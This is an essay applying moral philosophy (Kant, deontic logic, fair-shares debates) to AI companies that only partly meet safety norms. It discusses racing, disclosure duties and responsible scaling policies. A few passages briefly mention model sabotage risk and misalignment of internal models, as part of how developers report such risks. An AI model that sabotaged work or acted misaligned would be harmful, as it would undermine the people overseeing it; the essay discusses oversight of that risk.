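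Constraints are hard to apply to danger because it comes in degrees. A constraint against imposing any risk at all would forbid driving to work, so a defender of constraints has to say how much risk is too much. A company above that level violates the constraint, however much it has improved. Constraints also don't remove the problem of other people failing to comply. *Rule Consequentialism and the Problem of Partial Acceptance* points out that partial compliance is also a problem for Kantian and contractualist theories, which don't judge rules simply by their results.

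### Permission to delay

A developer may accept that a norm binds it and ask for more time to comply. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant considered when such a delay is acceptable. He listed six preliminary rules for ending war between states and held that three require immediate obedience. These forbid signing a peace treaty while secretly reserving a reason for a future war, interfering by force in another state's government, and using methods of war, such as assassination, that would destroy the trust needed for peace. The other three, which allow delay, forbid acquiring other states by inheritance or purchase, keeping standing armies, and borrowing money to fund conflicts abroad.

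Kant calls a rule that grants such a permission a permissive law. Under such a law, states may wait if acting too hastily would damage the goal, but they must not lose sight of it or put it off indefinitely. He mentions the emperor Augustus's saying about paying on the Greek calends, a date that never came because the Greek calendar had no calends. A company that promises to adopt a safeguard "when the industry is ready", but does nothing to get the industry ready, is in effect also postponing it indefinitely.

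Kant also distinguishes starting a wrong from continuing one. He holds that states must stop acquiring other states at once but may take time to free those they already hold. The equivalent for AI would be to immediately stop training new models without adequate safeguards, but to allow some time to fix models that people already depend on. A company that fixes its existing products while rushing to build the next one does roughly the opposite.

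Competition can be a reason for delay on Kant's view, but only indirectly. He allowed states to abolish standing armies gradually, even though he thought these armies lead states to outdo each other without limit. However, the delay has to serve peace rather than the state's advantage. Similarly, a developer would have to show that moving faster towards the norm would set back safety, not just its own position. Kant's rule against treachery applies even during war, because enemies must later trust each other enough to make peace. By the same reasoning, a developer in a close race shouldn't falsify its safety results, since its rivals could hardly trust it afterwards in an agreement to slow down.

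*Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (Simmons, 2010) develops Rawls's test for policies adopted until the ideal can be met, which should be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to lead towards that ideal. A company that does three weeks of security work instead of six could pass if it spends some of that time building tools that will let it provide the full six weeks' protection in less time next year. It fails if it lobbies for a law that makes three weeks the permanent standard.

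The last part of the test is demanding. Moen reports the main argument for aiming at an ideal, which is that without one people pursue small, immediate gains and miss larger, later ones. He also reports Wiens's objection that without a detailed account of causes, nobody can say which steps lead to the ideal, and that the defenders of ideals haven't provided one. Whole societies are so complicated that the target may have to keep changing as people learn more. A developer's safeguards are a smaller problem, and sometimes the causes are fairly clear, as when this year's security tools can be reused next year. It is much less clear whether one company's restraint will eventually lead to an agreement among all companies. A company that justifies a shortfall by the prospect of such an agreement is relying on the part of the forecast it knows least about.

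### Saunders's principles for a race

After three years at OpenAI, William Saunders set out eight principles in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He describes AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI able to do roughly most of what a human can. He wanted rules that would still guide him if he were biased, misinformed or manipulated, and he compares his approach to rule consequentialism. His example of what can go wrong is the Manhattan Project, where scientists set out to build an atomic bomb before Hitler could, and the work continued after that reason had gone.

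He counts someone as racing if they do something that would otherwise be bad for other people, on the grounds that it is better for the world if they win than if a rival does. Four of his principles cover how to act while racing, so they are concessive in Estlund's sense, and following them doesn't show that the race was justified.

Several of the eight principles can be met to varying degrees. Principle 1 is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow for risky decisions. Consulting a legislature is better than consulting only colleagues, and consulting the public and other countries is better still. But Saunders says that these decisions must at least involve people without a conflict of interest. Consulting more people who have one adds little, because ten executives with shares in the company are no more independent than three. Partly meeting Principle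 4, which is to keep accurate information about the race, is also useful. Published test scores give a rough idea of where rivals stand, and tracking the construction of data centres gives a better one. Saunders warns that a competitor that got close by copying may be unable to overtake.

Principle 6 is to make a serious attempt at alternatives to racing, such as negotiating, attracting the rival's scientists, or competing over reliability instead of raw ability. Trying one of these is better than trying none, and talks take few resources compared with a race. Saunders gives OpenAI "partial credit" for one unsuccessful attempt. But the attempt must be serious, because a company could otherwise make a token offer, be refused, and claim it had no choice but to race, without having reduced the danger.

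Two principles fail if a company follows only the convenient half. Principle 5 is to estimate how bad it would be for a rival to win and weigh that against the dangers of racing. A company that studies only its rival's faults will be more eager to race than if it had studied nothing. Principle 2 is not to impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater. Saunders asks for equal rigour about benefits and risks, review by independent people, and a wide margin. He suggests that benefits 1.1 times the harms wouldn't be enough, but perhaps 10 times would be. Without a wide margin, a company that estimated the benefits at twice the harms, but could be wrong by a factor of three, might go ahead when the true benefits were only two-thirds of the harms.

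Saunders also ranks the evidence, from a general feeling that the system is safe to mathematical proof, which he considers impossible for AI. Between these he places arguments that nobody outside has checked, extensive tests that fail to find dangerous abilities, and a safety case that scientists broadly accept. The company learns more with each step up this ranking, but each step doesn't necessarily give it more permission to release the system. If developers have patched a system's dangerous behaviour without understanding it, Saunders considers the remaining risk unacceptable where a catastrophe is possible, even though the company knows more than it did when it had only a feeling. Evidence accumulates by degrees but release is a yes-or-no decision, so a company can do 80% of the work and still not be justified in releasing the system.

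Principles 3 and 7 are among three that lose most of their point if a company meets them only in part. Principle 3 is to have an exit strategy, with written conditions for leaving the race and a plan for doing so. Saunders doesn't expect a laboratory to close; it could instead stop making its models more capable and work on making existing ones more reliable. But conditions without a workable plan provide no exit, and may persuade worried employees to stay by making them think there is one. Principle 7 is not to give power to people who can't be held accountable. Some of the atomic scientists petitioned President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using the bomb, but they had already handed over the power to decide, and the petition never reached him. An AI company with a safety committee whose advice the chief executive can override has a similar weakness. The committee may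 well improve ordinary decisions, but it can't stop a chief executive who is determined to go ahead.

Principle 8 is to notice when you can't uphold your own principles. Warning signs include being kept uninformed and seeing bad decisions go uncorrected, and Saunders thinks the safest default in that situation is to leave. This directly challenges the argument that partial success is a reason to keep trying, and it is hard to reconcile with part of his own experience. An early draft of OpenAI's safety framework didn't say whether the company would release a system it had rated at the most dangerous level. He and several colleagues objected, and the company committed not to release such systems unless it could reduce the risk. He remained unhappy that the chief executive had the final say, and he eventually resigned. Many or all of the others who had spoken up left too. Each may have been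 right to go, but their departures left fewer people inside the company to defend the commitment they had won.

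## Whether falling short can be right or only less wrong

Suppose a safety norm does bind a company, and the company meets only half of it. Some people will think it did the right thing in a bad situation. Others will think it did wrong but wasn't to blame, or that it was to blame but could have done worse. These verdicts are easy to confuse because people who hold any of them can agree that half was better than nothing.

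The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifications from excuses in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility for an act but denies that it was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility for it.

A company might release a model before finishing the tests its own policy requires. If criminals are exploiting a software flaw to shut down hospitals and the model can repair it, the release may be justified. If an outside laboratory falsely reported that the tests were complete, and the company had no reason to doubt the report, the company has an excuse. If the company skipped the tests to match a rival's launch but kept its misuse filters, the release was wrong, but less wrong than it would have been without the filters.

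| Verdict | Blame | Apology | Duties afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified | None | None, though it owes an explanation | Finish the tests and compensate anyone the release harmed |
| Excused | Little or none | For the mistake, but not for bad faith | Put things right and check the next laboratory's work |
| Wrong but better than doing less | Some, though less than for dropping the filters too | For the decision itself | Withdraw the model if possible, repair the harm and stop skipping tests |

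Someone who acts justifiably can still owe compensation. Joel Feinberg imagined a backpacker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to keep warm. He did nothing wrong, but he should still pay for the furniture. Excuses tend to be temporary. A company that trusted a dishonest laboratory can't use that excuse for what it does after learning the truth.

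Competitive pressure resembles duress more than any other excuse, but only weakly. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, duress requires a threat of unlawful force that a person of reasonable firmness couldn't have resisted. A rival's product launch is not a threat of force, and companies often resist the temptation to copy their rivals.

In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short in its first year under its safety policy, and its account contains something like each verdict. It finished one round of tests three days late, but the delay made the tests better, which is a justification. In one domain, it didn't design its tests to establish a safety margin that the policy mentioned, because its methods couldn't predict the margin confidently, which is closer to an excuse. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for bringing out a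 model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic offered neither a justification nor an excuse for that, but it judged the risk of seriously underestimating its models to be low and began tracking such gaps. It concluded that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

Whether a shortfall was right or only less wrong affects how a company should respond to it. Anthropic responded to the late tests by extending the interval between them from three months to six. If the delay was justified, the old rule was too strict and it made sense to relax it. If the delay was wrong, the company should have kept the rule and hired more testers.

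Comparing a company with others doesn't settle which verdict is correct. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. The best company may have a justification for falling short, an excuse, or neither.

### Duties that arise from breaking a duty

Some duties apply only to people who have already failed to meet another duty. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. "If you release an unsafe model, at least monitor it" is an example. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross included duties of reparation, which rest on a person's earlier wrongful acts, in his list of basic duties.

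This looks like common sense, but it is surprisingly hard to state in logic. Roderick Chisholm showed the difficulty in *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963) with four sentences, given here in slightly simpler words:

1. A certain man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
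4. He doesn't go.

These sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Standard deontic logic, the simplest formal theory of duties, can't preserve both features. It writes O(p) for "it ought to be that p" and counts O(p) as true if p holds in every ideal situation, where everyone does what they should. It follows that O(p) and O(p → q) together give O(q), and that O(p) and O(not p) can't both be true. With g for "he goes" and t for "he tells them", the sentences give:

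O(g) and O(g → t), so O(t)

not g, and not g → O(not t), so O(not t)

The man therefore ought to tell his neighbours and ought not to tell them, which the logic forbids.

Rewriting the sentences doesn't help much. If we write sentence 2 as g → O(t), it follows trivially from the fact that he doesn't go, because in this logic any "if" statement is true when its first half is false. If we write sentence 3 as O(not g → not t), it follows from his duty to go. He goes in every ideal situation, so every statement that begins "if he doesn't go" is true in all of them. By the same reasoning, it ought to be that if he doesn't go, he burns down his neighbours' house.

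Ideal situations contain no breaches, so they give no guidance about what to do after one. Hooker avoided a similar problem by designing his moral code for a world where some people don't accept it.

An unsafe model raises the same puzzle. A company ought to hold the model back, and if it does, its staff ought to fix the model instead of monitoring users. If it releases the model, they ought to monitor users. The company releases the model anyway. In standard deontic logic, it follows that the staff ought to monitor users and also ought not to monitor them.

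Bengt Hansson proposed a solution in 1969, which David Lewis and others later developed. They rank situations from better to worse, instead of dividing them into ideal ones and the rest. O(q | p), read as "given p, it ought to be that q", is true if q holds in the best situations where p holds. For the unsafe model, the ranking is:

hold it back and fix it > release it and monitor it > release it and don't monitor it

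If the company releases the model, it ought to monitor it, because a monitored release is better than an unmonitored one. But holding the model back is better than either. The duty to monitor comes from comparing the two kinds of release, so it is not a reason to release the model.

A drawback of this solution is that it rules out an inference many people would want to make. From "given a release, the company ought to monitor" and "there was a release", one can't conclude that the company simply ought to monitor. One reply is that duties change with time, so that once the company has released the model, it can no longer choose to have held it back, and monitoring is the best it can do.

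That reply overlooks that a company can still switch off a model running on its own servers. It ought to do so, and monitoring is only what it should do until then or if it refuses. If the company has published the weights, it can't take them back, but it also can't monitor what people do with their own copies, so the advice to "at least monitor it" is least useful for these releases, which are the hardest to undo.

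### Gentle murder

In *Gentle Murder, or the Adverbial Samaritan* (1984), James Forrester described a case that the passage of time can't resolve. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to murder him gently. Smith does murder Jones, so he ought to murder him gently. Murdering someone gently entails murdering them. In standard deontic logic, if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it entails, so Smith ought to murder Jones.

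A company could make the same mistake in a less obvious form. Suppose everyone agrees that if the company is going to release an unsafe model, it ought to release the model with monitoring. The company is going to release the model, and releasing it with monitoring still means releasing it. The company might then claim that even its critics think it ought to release the model.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong replied in 1985 that the "ought" applies to the gentleness, not the murder. Given that Smith is committing a murder, it ought to be a gentle one. Likewise, the critics think that the release ought to be monitored if it happens, but they needn't think that it ought to happen. Other philosophers reject the rule that if an act ought to be done, so ought everything it entails, which also blocks the company's argument.

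People can misread advice on limiting the harm from breaking a rule as permission to break it. If a regulator publishes detailed instructions for monitoring unsafe models, some companies may infer that releasing such models is acceptable. Cities that give clean needles to people who inject drugs are similarly accused of condoning drug use. The companies' inference is invalid, but the regulator should still consider how many will make it, and should probably repeat the main rule against releasing unsafe models at the top of the instructions.

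### The All or Nothing Problem

Doing part of what one should can also look worse than not getting involved. Joe Horton presented a puzzle about this in *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017). A building is about to collapse on two children. You could save one or both of them, but either way the building will crush your arms. Three claims seem true:

- You may save neither child, because losing your arms is too great a sacrifice for morality to demand.
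- It would be wrong to save only one, because you could save both for the same sacrifice.
- Saving one is better than saving neither.

If saving neither child is permissible and saving only one is wrong, it seems that someone who won't save both ought to save neither. But acting on that conclusion would be terrible for the child they would otherwise have saved.

AI companies may face a similar choice. A company could stay out of frontier development, take part with half the safeguards, or take part with all of them. Nobody has to start an AI company, so staying out is permissible. If using all the safeguards is no more burdensome than using half, using half is wrong. But using half might still be better for the world than staying out. In the invented example from the start, if A were certain to lead by taking part, persuading it to leave the field to C instead of cutting corners would have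 raised the yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.8% to 3%.

Amodei relies on a claim like this when he explains why he helped found Anthropic. He believed that a careful company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. That depends on who would otherwise take the company's place and how its presence affects the race, so we can't assume it the way we can assume that one surviving child is better than none.

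The cases differ in two other ways. First, saving the second child requires no extra sacrifice, whereas many safeguards are expensive. The puzzle therefore applies best to cheap safeguards, such as stopping ordinary employees from copying the model weights. A company that leaves those out can't use expense as an excuse. Second, someone who saves one child doesn't put anyone else in danger, but an AI company does. The company is more like an ambulance driver who speeds through a crowded street to save a patient and doesn't bother to turn on the siren. Even if the trip saves more lives than it takes, the driver owes the pedestrians a better justification for leaving the siren off, since turning it on would have been easy.

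Horton's solution is that whether you may save neither child depends on what you are willing to do. If you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you can't cite that loss as a reason to save neither, so you ought to save both. This works less well for AI companies because taking part usually isn't a sacrifice, and the founders may become very rich. If a company could make a fortune and greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, it would be harder to see why it is permitted to stay out. The better reason for staying out is that taking part endangers people, and that reason still applies to a company that is willing to take part.

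Theron Pummer's solution in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) is that you ought to save both children or neither, but if you aren't going to save both, you may save one or neither. The duty is conditional, like the duty to monitor an unsafe model, so it never requires a reluctant rescuer to leave both children to die. Someone who saves only one still acts wrongly, because they could have saved both.

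Another response is to deny that a permissible act is always preferable to a wrong one. Saving one child is wrong only in comparison with saving two, which doesn't affect whether saving one is better than saving neither. One could also deny that saving one is wrong, but then it would be acceptable to let the other child die for no reason.

Pummer's answer seems the most useful here. Critics can tell a company to add the missing safeguards without telling it that it would do better to leave the field. But this holds only if operating with half the safeguards is better than staying out. If the company would just add another dangerous system to the world, staying out is the next best option after full compliance, and the company should stay out unless it is going to adopt all the safeguards.

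### Whether to count one's own predicted failure

A company that starts with good intentions may also have reason to expect that it won't carry them out. This is the predicament of Professor Procrastinate, the reviewer from the previous section who would accept the job and then never do it. Jackson and Pargetter, who introduced him in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), stressed that nothing would prevent him from writing the review. Suppose the outcomes have these values:

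| What the professor does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines, so that someone else writes it | 6 |
| Accepts and doesn't write it | 0 |

Possibilists think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, compare what would actually happen in each case. They think he ought to decline, because the result would be worth 6 if he declined and 0 if he accepted.

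Actualists can also say that the professor ought to accept and write the review, since that whole course of action is worth 10 and he could follow it. So he ought to accept and write the review, but he ought not to accept. These claims would contradict each other if a duty to do two things always implied a duty to do each of them. Actualists reject that rule, which is similar to the one used to derive a duty to murder from a duty to murder gently. They add that the professor could still fulfill the duty to do both, since he would no longer have a duty to decline if he were going to write the review.

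The main objection to actualism is that it seems to excuse people from obligations because of their own vices. An AI company might argue that it ought not to pause for three months because its managers would waste the time and then rush the launch. An actualist could agree, but would add that the company ought to pause and use the time well. The company is violating that duty, and admits as much when it predicts that it would waste the time.

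Possibilism has the opposite problem, since following it can lead to the worst outcome. Suppose a company has dropped its safeguards in the last month of every project. It would be best for the company to train a new model and finish the safeguards, second best not to train the model, and worst to train it and drop the safeguards again. A possibilist would tell the company to start training because it could finish the safeguards this time, but few people who knew its record would give that advice.

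Douglas Portmore has proposed a view between the two, called securitism. It holds that what an agent ought to do depends on what the agent can secure now. The professor ought to accept if he could form a resolution today that would last until the deadline and get the review written, and otherwise he ought to decline.

This view suits companies well, because they have better ways of binding themselves than professors do. Before training starts, a company could sign a contract that lets an outside evaluator block the release until the safeguards are ready. If the contract would hold, the company has secured the good outcome and can start. But if the company could cancel it as soon as a rival pulled ahead, it has secured very little and should decide whether to start based on its record. A company is also less unified than a person. The board that approves a project in January may not be able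 to control the executives who launch it in June, or may have new members by then. In that respect, the board is more like the professor's assistant, though the company as a whole is still in the professor's position.

### What a developer owes after falling short

A developer that has fallen short has at least three duties. It should say so, because users, regulators and other developers may be relying on it to meet the norm. It should limit the damage, for the same reason that it should monitor an unsafe model. And if it blames the conditions it works under, it should try to change them, since otherwise it could use the same excuse forever.

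Two texts turn these duties into procedures. One is in METR's post *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which set out the idea behind frontier safety frameworks. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, so it suggested an escape clause that would let a developer keep scaling (building more capable models) in some scenarios even though this was no longer safe. The other is the part of Anthropic's 2026 policy on going ahead based on marginal risk.

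| | METR's escape clause | Anthropic's marginal-risk procedure |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The developer believes that other developers' scaling poses unacceptably high risk | Anthropic finds that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead |
| What must come first | It has exhausted other ways to prevent the risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation | No such condition |
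| What the developer admits | Its scaling is no longer safe, and the catastrophic risks are immediate | Certain models pose significant risks in absolute terms |
| Whom it tells | Employees, the board and state authorities | The public, in a report with some redactions |
| What it explains | That it is invoking the clause | How its models and safeguards compare with rivals', how this affected the decision, and the benefits of going ahead |
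| Who approves | Nobody in particular, but the developer is accountable | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Advocacy | Keep working with authorities on immediate limits for every developer, including itself | Report what it did to raise awareness and encourage regulation |

METR's clause is much harder to invoke honestly than Anthropic's procedure. A developer that had barely lobbied for regulation couldn't use METR's clause, because it wouldn't have exhausted the alternatives. Anthropic's procedure requires the company to describe its advocacy, and a short list would satisfy the wording even if it embarrassed the company. An executive would also find it easier to write that a model poses significant absolute risk, as Anthropic's procedure requires, than to tell a government that the company's work is no longer safe, as METR's clause requires.

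Anthropic's procedure is stronger than METR's clause on publicity and approval. METR's clause doesn't require the developer to tell the public or to get permission from anyone who could refuse it. Anthropic has to publish its reasoning and share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. But the board and the trust have a veto only if marginal risk plays a "major role". Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve the report together, and that officer also makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy.

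Delay may weaken the disclosure. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, so the public may learn about a decision long after the company makes it. Anthropic partly addresses this for models it uses only internally. If it determines that one could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

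If a developer used the clause, METR expected it to limit the damage by continuing rigorous testing and giving priority to protective measures. Anthropic promises that when a risk report describes a safeguard, it will keep to that description or else "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Because of the "or", a company that drops a safeguard and reports the change has kept this promise. It would still have done something wrong under a contrary-to-duty obligation, which would require it to keep the safeguard and, if it didn't, to report the change. Anthropic softens this by adding that it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

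Both procedures also depend on the developer first judging that the danger is high, which it has an interest in not doing. An outside reviewer can help. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used confidential data to assess the models Anthropic had in mid-July. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic stated in a filing to investors that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The filing therefore doesn't show that METR was right about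 the July models, but it does show how much room for judgement there is in deciding when a threshold has been met.

A company may also go through a long period when it can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. Anthropic described a similar situation in February 2026. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, but admitted that crossing it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This is a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, because the company can start disclosing what it knows without first declaring an emergency.

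Neither text covers a developer that goes ahead without a justification. METR's clause gives permission, and Anthropic has to explain in its risk reports why it believes the benefits justify the risks. A company that went ahead only because it wanted the market would have to misstate its motives to use either procedure. It should still disclose and limit the danger, but as part of an apology.

The duty to change the conditions is the hardest to check. Amodei has proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators inside the companies, as well as limits on how fast AI improves itself and how fast frontier development proceeds. Since the law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, it addresses the reason the company gives for not following its own recommendations alone. Mowshowitz reports a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that an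 earlier draft bill, which Anthropic shared with Congress, would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it extremely hard for the federal executive to block a dangerous system. Amodei replied with a list of the company's costly choices, including its support for California's Senate Bill 53. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly but doubts that the draft bill was clearly better than passing nothing. Anthropic could truthfully list that bill in a risk report as a step to encourage regulation, so readers would have to read the bill itself to judge whether the company had met this duty.

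## What a developer owes when others do not comply

A developer whose rivals ignore a safety norm can do its fair share (what it would owe if everyone complied), do more to make up for what the others leave undone, or do less. The political philosopher David Miller distinguishes these three responses in *Taking up the slack?* (2013).

Suppose ten AI companies ought to jointly fund $100 million of research on detecting dangerous abilities in new models, and a fair share is $10 million each. Five refuse. The other five could each pay $10 million and leave the research half funded, each pay $20 million and fund it fully, or pay nothing.

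Miller thinks justice requires each company to do only its fair share. The companies that refuse are agents who remain responsible for what they fail to do, so he thinks it would be wrong to shift their burden onto the others. He accepts that there may still be a humanitarian duty to step in. Kugelberg and Stemplowska reply in *Partial Compliance Theory* that people don't usually refuse to help the victim of a wrong on the grounds that the wrongdoer is responsible for it.

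The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people should do more than their share when others don't do theirs. In the kind of example he is best known for, ten children are drowning in a pond and ten adults on the shore could save one each, but nine of the adults walk away. Singer thinks the last adult should save all ten children if she can. Her obligation is the same whether the other nine chose to leave or a fallen tree blocked their path.

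### Murphy's limit on what compliers must do

The most developed defence of fair shares comes from Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). It concerns beneficence, the duty to promote other people's well-being. Murphy's compliance condition is that a principle of beneficence should not demand more of those who comply as others comply less. A review of the book describes the condition as a ceiling, so that the demands on someone who complies never exceed what they would be under full compliance. If s(c) is the sacrifice that the principle demands of each complier when a fraction c of people comply, then

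s(c) ≤ s(1) for every c

Murphy criticizes what he calls the optimizing principle, which requires everyone to do as much good as they can. Under that principle, s(c) tends to rise as c falls. In the research example, s(1) is $10 million, but when half the companies refuse, the principle could require $20 million from each of the rest.

Murphy objects that the optimizing principle makes compliers carry responsibilities that belong to other people. In his view, the duty to help belongs to everyone who can help, and each of them owes a fair share of the total. Someone who has done that share doesn't owe more because others have done nothing. Murphy doesn't think that morality demands too much in general, a complaint he believes does little more than defend the status quo.

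Murphy's condition limits how much people must sacrifice, but doesn't tell them to act as if everyone else were complying. A discussion below the blog post *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) gives the example of Bob, who needs two doses of a drug. One dose would only make him sick, while two would make him equally sick but prevent a much worse disease. If you and someone else should each give him one dose and the other person refuses, you shouldn't give him just one. Murphy's view allows for this, because you could make an equally large sacrifice in some more useful way.

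If fair shares are measured by sacrifice, a company may owe less work when its rivals do not comply. Take the earlier case of five companies that should each spend six weeks on security, and suppose that full compliance costs each of them $50 million in delayed sales. If only one complies, it also loses customers, and the six weeks cost it $200 million, four times the sacrifice for the same work. If its sacrifice is capped at $50 million and every week costs the same, it owes only a week and a half. Murphy's condition could therefore excuse a developer from most of what a safety norm requires because its rivals ignore the norm, provided that the norm is a duty of beneficence.

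### Who should bear the cost of other people's failures

Murphy hesitates to call the optimizing principle unfair, because he thinks unfairness in the standard sense means treating people differently. When some people don't comply, the principle still makes the same demand on everyone, including those who are doing nothing. Keith Horton (not the Joe Horton who wrote about the collapsing building) argues in *Fairness and Fair Shares* (2011) that the principle is unfair in an ordinary sense. He imagines a prisoner who does a month of extra work in return for extra rations. The warden then demands a second month, and says in his defense that he treats all the prisoners this way. The warden is still being unfair, because he has broken an agreement. Horton argues that making compliers do other people's work is also unfair, because everyone who should contribute to a common task ought to share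 its burdens, not only those who do contribute.

Horton's point appears to strengthen Murphy's case, but he uses it against Murphy's absolute limit, because considerations of fairness vary in strength and something more important can outweigh them. In his example, Jane and John come across two drowning children, and each should save one at little sacrifice. John refuses. Murphy's condition implies that Jane may let the second child drown, and Horton reads Murphy as accepting this, although Kugelberg and Stemplowska think Murphy may exempt some special emergencies. Horton replies that Jane is unlucky to be with John, but the unfairness to her is slight and a child's life easily outweighs it. If the second rescue required a great sacrifice from her, the unfairness might be decisive.

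On Keith Horton's view, a company should contribute an extra $1 million if that would complete the detection research, but it might be entitled to refuse if it had to cover the shares of all five companies that dropped out.

*Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* adds the objection that if it is unfair for compliers to sacrifice more because others shirk, it is much more unfair for people in desperate need to go without help for the same reason, since they have also done nothing wrong and have far more to lose. One reader of the post gives the example of German citizens during the Holocaust. Under full compliance, Hitler would have given up his plans, so citizens would have had to sacrifice almost nothing to prevent the genocide. Capping their duty at that level would have required almost nothing of them in reality, even though Hitler did not comply.

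Much AI safety work is also needed only because some people behave badly. Companies protect their models because someone might steal them, and filter requests because someone might want to build a weapon. If everyone behaved well, there would be no thieves or terrorists, and a developer's fair share of this work would be close to zero. A defender of fair shares could reply that "everyone" means only the developers, but would then have to explain why a developer must take on extra burdens because of criminals and not because of its rivals.

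It is also unclear when to work out the shares. Kugelberg and Stemplowska point out that adults might arrive at the pond twenty seconds apart, so there may be no obvious moment to count them. What people owe seems to depend on what is left to do. If one adult quickly saved all ten children, nobody would think the other nine still had to save one each.

Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, agrees that having to do more than one's share is unfair, but blames those who shirk rather than the principle that requires others to step in. Shirkers wrong both the people they fail to rescue and the people who do their work for them. One of his examples is Mare Nostrum, an Italian naval operation credited with rescuing about two hundred thousand people in the Mediterranean in one year. Italy then asked the rest of the European Union to help with the cost. It had a reasonable complaint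 against the other governments, but not against the migrants. Likewise, a careful AI company can reasonably complain that careless rivals make its safeguards more expensive. It can ask legislators to make those rivals comply, but the complaint gives it no claim against the public.

A duty to take up the slack for others can also encourage them to contribute less. Naima Chahboun argues in *Perverse Incentives in Justice Theory* that such a duty creates a game of Chicken, in which people gain by irrevocably committing themselves not to contribute. Suppose that two companies need a shared system for spotting dangerous users. It costs 8 and is worth 10 to each of them, but half a system is worthless. If they split the cost, each gains 6. If one company has a duty to take up the slack and always fulfills it, the other can refuse to pay and gain 10, leaving the dutiful company with 2. If neither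 company will ever pay more than half, a company that refuses gains nothing, so both have good reason to contribute.

Chahboun defends Murphy more directly in *The limits of nonideal duties* (2024), which she describes as a partial vindication. She argues that three common objections to fair shares fail to rebut his account. On her reading, his account may require people to do as much for third parties as a duty to take up the slack would, or more. This could happen if helping everyone would require great sacrifice even under full compliance, because each person's fair share would then be large, whereas many people who believe in taking up the slack think that the duty to help ends when the sacrifice becomes too great.

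She also argues that defenders of taking up the slack tend not to explain where the duty ends. This is a reasonable criticism of Keith Horton. He explains why the fairness objection grows stronger as the sacrifice grows, but not how large the sacrifice must be to defeat the duty, so a company could accept his view without knowing whether it owes $12 million or $20 million. Still, for duties to help, a limit that is hard to locate seems better than one that lets Jane walk away from the second child.

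### A joint project or a constraint

Murphy applies his condition only to beneficence, not to constraints such as the prohibition on killing, because constraints bind each person separately. With constraints, he writes, "we are not in it together, but each on our own". He compares sharing out the burdens of a constraint to expecting four parents from two unconnected families to treat all their children fairly between them. Someone whose neighbours are murderers may find it harder to live peacefully, but that doesn't permit them to kill anyone.

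So a developer needs to know which kind of norm it is dealing with. One test is whether it could meet the norm by doing nothing. A company that closed down and securely deleted its models would satisfy a norm against releasing dangerous ones, but not a norm of helping to pay for research. Unlike the danger to the children in the pond, which exists whether or not Jane walks past, the danger from a model exists only if someone builds it.

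If ten more companies joined the research project, each company's fair share would fall from $10 million to $5 million. But a developer doesn't owe the public half as much care just because twice as many companies are building AI.

Who can complain, and to whom, also matters. In *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, Valentini imagines a university that ought to reform its staff contracts so that students don't miss classes when a teacher is away. If 70% of the staff do their share toward this reform and 30% don't, the students can complain about the university and the 30%. She argues that the students normally have no right to extra work from the 70%, though it might be wrong of those staff not to do it. By contrast, someone endangered by a company's model can complain to that company about its own conduct, and the company can't answer that it has already done its share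 of not endangering people.

There is still a serious argument for treating safety as a joint project. A developer can't make the public safe alone, and no workable constraint can forbid all risk. If some total risk is acceptable, developers have to divide it among themselves, much as countries might divide a limit on carbon emissions. Suppose the public could reasonably accept a total 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year from five developers, or about 0.1% from each. How much care each developer owes would then depend partly on how many others there were.

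But this doesn't help a developer that wants to match its rivals. Suppose that five developers share a risk allowance of 0.5%, and four of them each impose a risk of 1%. Together those four have used about eight times the allowance, so the fifth couldn't bring the total back to 0.5% even by closing. A duty to take up the slack might require the fifth to impose no risk at all if that would do some good, while a fair share of the allowance would limit it to 0.1%, so neither would let it match the others at 1%.

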